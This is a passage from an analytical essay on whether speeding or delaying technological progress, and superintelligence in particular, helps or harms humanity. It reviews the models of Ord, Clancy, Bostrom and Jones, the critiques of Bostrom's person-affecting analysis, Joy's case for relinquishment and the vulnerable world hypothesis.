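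Safety research may also depend on progress in AI more than Yudkowsky assumed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that many safety experiments require AI models, and that safety research becomes more relevant as researchers learn which techniques will lead to superintelligence. If so, an extra year of research is most valuable when superintelligence is close, and slower growth decades earlier is a poor way to gain that year.

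## Is it good for future generations if all progress comes sooner?

The pace of progress affects how good people's lives are as well as whether humanity survives. The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, not only people alive today. It seems to give a simple reason to speed up progress, because if life keeps getting better, every later generation gains when the improvements arrive earlier.

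### The price of delay

Bostrom (2003) quantified this reason in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and that an advanced civilization could get 10^42 computing operations per second from each. Simulating a human mind might take 10^17 operations per second, so the stars could support 10^38 people at a time. Each century of delay in settling the stars would then lose about 10^38 possible lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also assumed ten billion biological humans per star, which gives a loss of over 10^13 lives per second. Both figures follow from his assumptions to within a factor of about three.

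Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even to a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and might therefore put speed first. Delay postpones the settlement of the stars, but an existential catastrophe would prevent it forever. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

That figure is also sound. If the settled future lasts a billion years at a steady level, one percent of it is ten million years. Bostrom expected galaxies to last for billions of years. Ord's figure for the yearly loss, one part in five billion, gives a longer delay of fifty million years. The number of lives per second doesn't matter because it affects both sides of the comparison equally.

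The length of the future does matter. In Thorstad's simplest model, where the risk stays at one in six per century forever, raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point is worth only about six years.

Bostrom compared the value of speed with the value of safety but did not ask how speed affects safety. His numbers imply that this question matters far more than the direct benefit of arriving early. In a billion-year future, arriving a year sooner is worth no more than a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ten-year leap, which raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, would be worth seven million years of such a future, compared with ten years for the head start itself. If the leap lowered the chance of survival by as much, the loss would far outweigh the head start.

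### A year gained or a year lost

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord identifies a gap in the case for advancing progress. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, culture and morals all permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. If quality of life is rising, the burst makes people in each later year better off. But humanity will end one day, and Ord asks whether the burst also makes that day come sooner.

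Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| One year ahead, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains a final year worth 6. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that improves from song to song. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

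The sun burning out or an asteroid strike would give humanity a fixed end date. Ord's examples of ends that progress could bring sooner are nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord proves the general result. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and a the length of the advance in years, then for small advances the change in the total is approximately

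(v₁ − v₀) × a if the end date is fixed, and −v₀ × a if the end moves too.

Neither formula contains the length of humanity's future or the values of the years in between. An advance is therefore worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless the longer future also reaches a higher value per year. Preventing extinction, by contrast, is worth more the longer the future is.

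Even if humanity's end date is fixed, bringing all progress forward does not guarantee a gain. It replaces a year like the present one with an extra year at the end, which may be worse if humanity dwindles as the stars fade. Ord points out that the most valuable advance would last only until humanity's peak, so that the extra year came at the peak instead.

If progress permanently sped up, so that people always achieved in 100 years what would have taken 101, and the end came correspondingly sooner, they would spend slightly less time at every level of well-being and lose about 1% of the whole future. But Ord doubts that many changes in speed are permanent. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so inventing it earlier probably only brought forward something that would have happened anyway.

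The bottom row of the table is worse only if people add up value over time. Someone who cared about the average value per year of humanity's existence would prefer it, because that average rises from 3 to 3.5. The result also reverses if the present year has negative value. A blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, notes that technology may have done great net harm if factory-farmed animals count, and people who think present harm outweighs present good would prefer to skip a year.

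### What Ord does not claim

Ord calls himself an advocate for progress, but he argues that we cannot tell from the historical rise in living standards whether the same progress brings humanity's end closer. He does not claim that advancing progress is bad, or that humanity is more likely to cause its own end than to meet one whose timing is fixed. He also leaves open the possibility that progress is better than stagnation, even if it shortens humanity's future.

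He suggests a way to rescue the case for speed. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, an advance breaks even when there is a 10% chance that the end date is fixed, because it then has a 10% chance of gaining the value of 9 present years and a 90% chance of losing one. If final years were a thousand times as good, the break-even chance would be 0.1%. The case for speed therefore looks strong to anyone who shares Bostrom's picture of the future, provided the advance does not itself make an early end more likely.

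The argument also covers only an advance in everything at once. Ord reasons that if this were harmful but faster moral or institutional progress were good, the remaining kinds of progress must be worse than the average. People might then even have reason to delay science, technology and economic growth.

### What moves when progress moves

Ord's argument seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that acceleration can lower cumulative risk. In his second case, faster progress makes humanity's end come sooner, while in their basic model it makes that end less likely to come at all.

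The difference is in what happens to the risk of the skipped year. Let v be the value of this year, r the chance of catastrophe during it, and W the expected value of everything afterwards if humanity survives. Without an advance, the future is worth v + (1 − r)W. Now suppose humanity skips to next year's condition.

If r is a state risk, humanity avoids it by skipping the year, so the future is worth W and the change is rW − v. If r is a transition risk, people still make the dangerous discoveries, only sooner, so the future is worth (1 − r)W and the change is −v, as in the bottom row of the table.

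In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, all risk is state risk. Ord allows that an advance could then be good even if it hastened all later dangers, as long as it skipped the danger of the year it jumped over. Ord also calls their formula with ζ, which covers both kinds of risk, promising.

Skipping a year of state risk is worthwhile only if rW is greater than v. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the rest of the future must be worth more than 1,000 present years. If it is 0.003% a year, the figure *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives for existing state risks, the future must be worth more than about 33,000. People who expect a future of millions of years would give up a present year to avoid either risk. But if humanity were about to enter a permanent risk of 1% a year, with each year as good as today's, its future would be worth only about a hundred present years. Giving up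 a present year to avoid a 0.1% risk would then save only a tenth of a year in expectation.

### Replies to Ord

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's two cases but argues that people should act as if civilization's end date is fixed. A civilization that destroys itself has probably spread less widely and governed itself less well than one that lasts until some outside event ends it, and it has had less time to grow. Most of the value is therefore likely to be in futures with a fixed end date, where faster progress helps.

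The point about growth is sound, but the point about time is weaker because the value of an advance does not depend on how long the future lasts. According to the post, its argument would fail if self-caused ends were 15 times as likely as fixed ends and futures with a fixed end were only ten times as valuable. But by Ord's formula, even with a one-in-16 chance of a fixed end, the argument would still hold if the final years of such a future were more than 16 times as good as the present.

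The post's more serious concession is that faster progress could make humanity more likely to cause its own end. Ord's two cases leave out this danger because they hold the cause of humanity's end constant and change only the date. In a long future, the danger could easily outweigh the benefit of earlier progress.

A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* objected that Ord seems to weight future and present well-being equally. A discount rate can reverse his result. If each year in the table counts about 10% less than the one before, advancing progress by a year becomes slightly beneficial even when it brings the end forward, because the four small early gains outweigh the large late loss. At a 5% discount rate, it is still harmful. Ord replies that discounting would turn the case for progress into a case for impatience, in which people today benefit at the expense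 of those alive at the end.

Another reason to discount, given in the response to the commenter, is that nobody knows how long humanity will survive. That is reasonable in itself, but a fixed discount for every calendar year assumes that the danger comes with time and that progress doesn't change it. Ord is asking whether progress does change it.

Another defense of progress is that societies are more stable when they grow steadily, by perhaps 3 to 5% a year. Ord finds this plausible but notes that it supports a particular growth rate. It could justify faster growth in an economy growing by 2% but count against faster growth in one already growing by 5%.

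### A world without one year of science

Ord left it to others to estimate how progress and danger are connected. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, tried to do this for engineered pandemics in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). The paper compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year.

In his study, a year of science eventually makes everyone 0.25% richer and provides a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. These benefits take about 74 years to reach the average person, with 20 years for research to become technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world. That year of science also brings forward by a year a dangerous period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He expects that period to begin in the late 2030s.

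Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.13% through income and 0.26% through health. It also exposes both descendants to one more year of danger. If d is the chance of dying in that year, each descendant's expected loss is d, so science breaks even when 2d equals 0.39%, or d is about 0.2%. The break-even point is lower in his two full models, at 0.13% and 0.15%. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

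Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the size of the danger. It brought together superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, and experts on the risks concerned. The table shows what he derived from each group's forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance that a person dies in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
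| Value of a dollar spent on science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Extra yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the future above which the extinction risk outweighs the benefits of science | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The second row uses Clancy's more realistic model of health and leaves out extinction. Under those assumptions, the benefits of science outweigh its dangers whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The last row measures the value of the future in years of the present world's total welfare, and its ranges come from his two models of health. If the experts are right, anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth more than about 500 such years should prefer the pause. If the superforecasters are right, the future must be worth tens of thousands of such years for the pause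 to be better.

On the impersonal view, even that threshold may be easy to meet. Ord notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and a million years at today's level of welfare would be more than ten times the highest figure in the table. If Clancy's basic model is right about how science affects the danger, people who expect a future that long should prefer the pause on either set of forecasts.

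In that model, faster science makes the dangerous period start earlier but doesn't make it end any sooner. The period ends only when something else, such as far more advanced AI, transforms the world, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. Each year of science therefore adds a year of danger. Clancy gives two reasons why this may be wrong. The discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible may already exist, in which case a pause would come too late. Science may also help to end the danger. About 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, which suggests that researchers respond quickly to a crisis. The experts' forecasts are also consistent with this, since their implied annual chance of a major engineered pandemic rises to 0.41% before 2050 and then falls to 0.13%.

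### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts. One of his reasons is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. Another is that participants most worried about AI also assigned much higher probabilities to natural catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism.

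Later results weaken this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened on 38 questions by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, while the experts gave it 21.4%. That error matters here because Clancy expects AI to make it easier to engineer viruses. Still, accuracy over three years is weak evidence of which group is better at judging the chance of extinction over a century.

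Clancy estimates a chance of about 6% that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He multiplies three probabilities: a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that a pause would come in time, and a 50% chance that science cannot end the danger sooner. He acknowledges that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but declines to calculate this because he distrusts models so far from historical experience.

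Six percent of the experts' extinction risk is about 0.0014%. In Clancy's more realistic model, the benefits of a year of science are worth about 3% of one year of the world's present welfare. By this rough calculation, the risk would outweigh the benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But this leaves out the cases in which faster science shortens the dangerous period. Clancy treats those cases as equally likely, and they could cancel much of the loss.

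He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, except in unusually dangerous fields such as research that makes viruses more harmful. He compares this to climate policy, where governments can cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidize renewable energy at the same time.

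## What do people alive today stand to lose by waiting?

In Clancy's study, the extinction risk from faster science outweighs the benefits only if the future is very valuable, and nearly all of that value belongs to people who do not exist yet. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people already alive. Extinction would be terrible for them because it would kill them, but without some great medical advance they will all die anyway.

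In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when superintelligence should arrive if only people alive today matter. He had earlier concluded, in *Astronomical Waste*, that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. In his new models, it is often best to go ahead within a decade, in some cases while the chance of killing everyone is still about 20%. He does not present this as his overall view, and he leaves the impersonal side of the question for later work.

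### An operation instead of a game

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery could kill the patient at once or bring many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skillful surgeon, but might die in the meantime. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because people who refuse to play stay safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

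His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

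(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom said in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model would be misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit on risk would fall from 97% to 77%.

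### Deaths that only one view counts

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed proportion of the risk each year, and he looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. The condition resembles the earlier one for how long to wait, but each person's own chance of dying now takes the place of the background hazard. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch (1 in 40 per year), m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and c the rate at which research shrinks the risk. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

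(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + c)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, they shouldn't wait at all. The best wait is shorter when research is very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, it is under two years if research removes 90% of the risk a year, because the risk soon falls far enough, and zero if research removes 1%, because waiting achieves little.

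The next table compares the dangers that different people might count while they wait. It uses the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 5% of its value each year.

| Danger counted during the wait | Annual rate | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing state risks, by Ord's estimates | 0.003% | 0.06% | about 116 years |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's existential hazard | 0.1% | 2% | about 46 years |
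| Ordinary deaths, at the world's present rate | 0.76% | 12% | about 10 years |
| Ordinary deaths, as Bostrom models them | 2.5% | 32% | none |

On the impersonal view, deaths from old age matter, but they hardly affect humanity's long-term prospects because new generations replace those who die. On the person-affecting view, someone who dies before the launch of superintelligence loses everything it could have offered them. Ordinary mortality is hundreds of times higher than Ord's figure for existing state risks, so the person-affecting view gives much stronger reason to launch soon, even with the same estimate of the danger from superintelligence.

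The table has two rows for ordinary deaths because Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1 in 40 chance of death each year. The actual rate is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 1 in 130 of the people alive. It is lower because most people alive today will die several decades from now, when they are old. At the actual rate, with a 20% starting risk and research that removes 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The person-affecting view still favors a fairly short wait, but a much longer one than in the basic model.

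### Four changes to the basic model

Bostrom then adds features to the model one at a time. The table shows the best wait after each addition. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
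| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
| Extra years worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting the future gives people alive today a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, although it usually makes people less patient, because most of what superintelligence offers them lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%.

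A better quality of life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favors an earlier date, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But even a limitless improvement would not justify launching when the risk is too high. With a 3% discount rate and research that removes 10% of the risk a year, people should still wait until the risk is below about 34%, because waiting improves their chance of reaching the better life.

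People are more cautious if each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, which makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times, before any discounting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people would then wait to launch until it reached 20.6%. That estimate comes from choices about lives of ordinary length and may not hold for lives many times longer. Someone who valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40 would prefer launching immediately to never launching only if the risk were below 50%, even without discounting.

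Finally, Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which favors an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. By the basic model's formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years.

Bostrom considers the objection that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life, so dying young is the greater misfortune. This would support giving priority to the young and launching much later. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. He thinks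 concern for relatives makes little difference, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents.

### Quickly to the capability, slowly to its use

In the model so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system they could deploy. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and general theories. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work, so progress should be faster until the easy improvements run out.

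In his example, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% for another year, 5 or 10% for five years, and 2% from then on. The first two stages cut the risk by almost half in 1.3 years, which would take over six years at a steady 10% a year. A pause is therefore most useful just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. One case assumes that the system is five years away and that research removes 10% a year both until then and during the five-year stage. The best pause is then 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

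If people could also choose when the system arrives, they should often bring it forward to reach this productive stage sooner. With a 20% risk today, the best policy in the model is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The first half of this advice depends more on the person-affecting view than the second half does. In the model, hurrying means launching after 1.3 years at a risk of about 10.5%, instead of after 5.3 years at about 8.2%. People alive today gain four years of protection from ordinary death. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would avoid only about 0.4 percentage points of existential risk in those four years, while the earlier launch would add 2.2 points. The model also assumes that safety work after the system exists would go just as well if researchers had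 five fewer years to prepare for it, which seems optimistic.

The best length for a pause also depends on how the death rate changes in the meantime. Suppose the system already exists and its risk is 50%. If other medicine had by then cut mortality to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years at half the discount rate. If the risk is instead 80% and near-ready AI systems double the death rate, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce, the best pause falls from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

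In another version, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to just over five years in another. In both scenarios, people do better than with a fixed launch date, provided the developer is willing to act on the results.

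### How a pause could do harm

In these models, a single person can set the launch date. In practice, governments and companies would have to bring about a pause, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help most. Work could move to less careful developers, or to the military if the rules exempted national security. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control that governments could use for other purposes.

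A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom imagines that the people deciding are always neither very old nor very sick, and would personally prefer to wait a few decades. Once those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference may be in charge.

Bostrom thinks that if a leading company pauses to use its head start for safety work, it avoids many of these problems, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A pause by governments could last longer, but would carry more risk of becoming permanent or of strengthening the military. Rivals might also not respect it. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

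### What extra wealth can buy

An older economic model shows how much of this impatience comes from the hope of longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones imagines an AI that, each year it runs, makes consumption grow by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, this multiple rises, and they have more to lose. They should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the extinction risk, which is 10 here. How soon that happens depends on γ, which again measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

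If γ is 1, the multiple rises so slowly that the AI should run for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, which makes people 57% richer with a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not switch the AI on at all for either value of γ, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk.

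In Jones's second model, society chooses between never using the AI and using it, which carries a single extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The row for a γ of 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate, comes from applying Jones's formula to that value.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, lifespans doubled |
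|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve people's lives, so at a γ of 3 even infinite consumption is not worth an existential risk above 2.6%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to over a quarter, because lower mortality and existential risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". With an effective discount rate of 1% a year and a death rate of 1%, the future is worth about 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years, which is enough to offset a 25% chance of losing everything even if the extra consumption is worth nothing.

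Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes the choice is now or never. If people could develop the same medicine later at a lower risk, future generations would still benefit from it, and only those who died in the meantime would miss out. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while people can still make AI safer.

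Tom Houlden's 2024 EA Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's first model. If the economy also grows by 2% a year without AI, people have less reason to gamble on AI, and in one case the best time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that cuts the AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and if either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety.

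Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labor if the extinction risk cannot be eliminated. As in Jones's model, this result can reverse if extra consumption can improve a life without limit.

### Objections to leaving out the future

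The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, attacked the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. The paper says it covers only the person-affecting view, which Häggström sees as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while others use it to justify racing ahead. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later.

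On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. For most generations the expected gain would have been too small, because a chance of living 1,400 years is worth less than 40 ordinary years if it is much below 3%. But if a medieval generation had had a real 5% chance, the gamble would have been worth taking under the simple model, and taking it would probably have left nobody alive today.

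Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a broader view, like one party in a parliament, and that it is useful to know what each party would want. He added that governments put the interests of their present citizens far above those of everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He said practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they lived out happy lives.

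The evidence on what people want is mixed. A commenter defending Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not find it uniquely bad. This suggests that most people are not strongly committed to the distant future, but it does not show that they would risk extinction for a longer life.

Häggström thinks most people would reject such a trade even at a 1% risk. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related point on LessWrong that people alive today want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that goes on after them, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that concern for parents weighs against concern for children, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded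 that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. Leaving out that wish is a serious omission even on the person-affecting view, because the people who have it are already alive.

The surgery comparison also raises the problem of consent, since a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, much as Ord does, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. When Kulveit raised a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the options, and that his analysis can likewise inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but the calculation averages over people who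 want very different things, and building superintelligence would expose even those who would refuse the risk.

Other readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned what the models include. One pointed out that a failed launch could leave people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death, whereas the models count failure only as the end of life. Another complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life greatly without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favor a later launch, but said it has been slow so far.

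A third reader measured how far the results depend on ignoring future generations entirely. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is eight months when the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, which gives people alive today a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from almost 19% to about 6%.

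## Can restraint itself be a lasting form of safety?

In Bostrom's models of superintelligence, every delay ends in a launch, and safety research makes the delay worthwhile. Some supporters of restraint instead want people to give up certain technologies permanently.

A delay succeeds if it lasts until people are better prepared, but a permanent ban has to last as long as humanity does. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks a ban, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Governments may catch the offender and restore the ban, but that may be too late if the technology can do irreversible harm the first time anyone uses it.

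### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy's (2000) *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, made the best-known case for giving up technologies permanently. It concerned robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and insisted that he was not against technology.

Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and protected information. Joy expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, which anyone can copy, so individuals or small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. The products of these technologies might also replicate. He wrote that "one bot can become many", whereas a bomb explodes only once.

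Joy considered two other ways out. The first was to settle space, but settlers would leave most of humanity behind and might take the danger with them. The second was to build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy feared this system might attack the biosphere itself, and thought shields against the other technologies would be just as dangerous. That left relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

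Joy admitted that this would be hard to enforce. After 1945, governments could keep nuclear weapons research in national laboratories and detect tests by their radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and legitimate work could look much like forbidden work. Inspectors would need access to businesses on an unprecedented scale, which would threaten privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

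A reply published the next month, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. His forecasts also have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything, was likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. A ban on self-replicating assemblers would therefore have prevented very little of use so far. But a broad ban on nanotechnology could have blocked useful products such as the fatty nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Anyone who wants to relinquish a technology before it exists has to guess how broad the ban should be.

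### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been mostly white (beneficial), with some gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than care, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

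Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of metal, some glass and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the excluded students would have tried to work out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once cities began to explode, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people for owning them, which Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario.

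The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
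- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not argue that it is true. He describes four ways a technology could cause such devastation.

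| Source of the danger | Example | Why people go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want to destroy |
| Powerful states gain from attacking | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Each side fears that the other will strike |
| Many small harms add up | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one | Each polluter gains a little |
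| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone believes it is safe |

### From halting technology to policing its use

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two.

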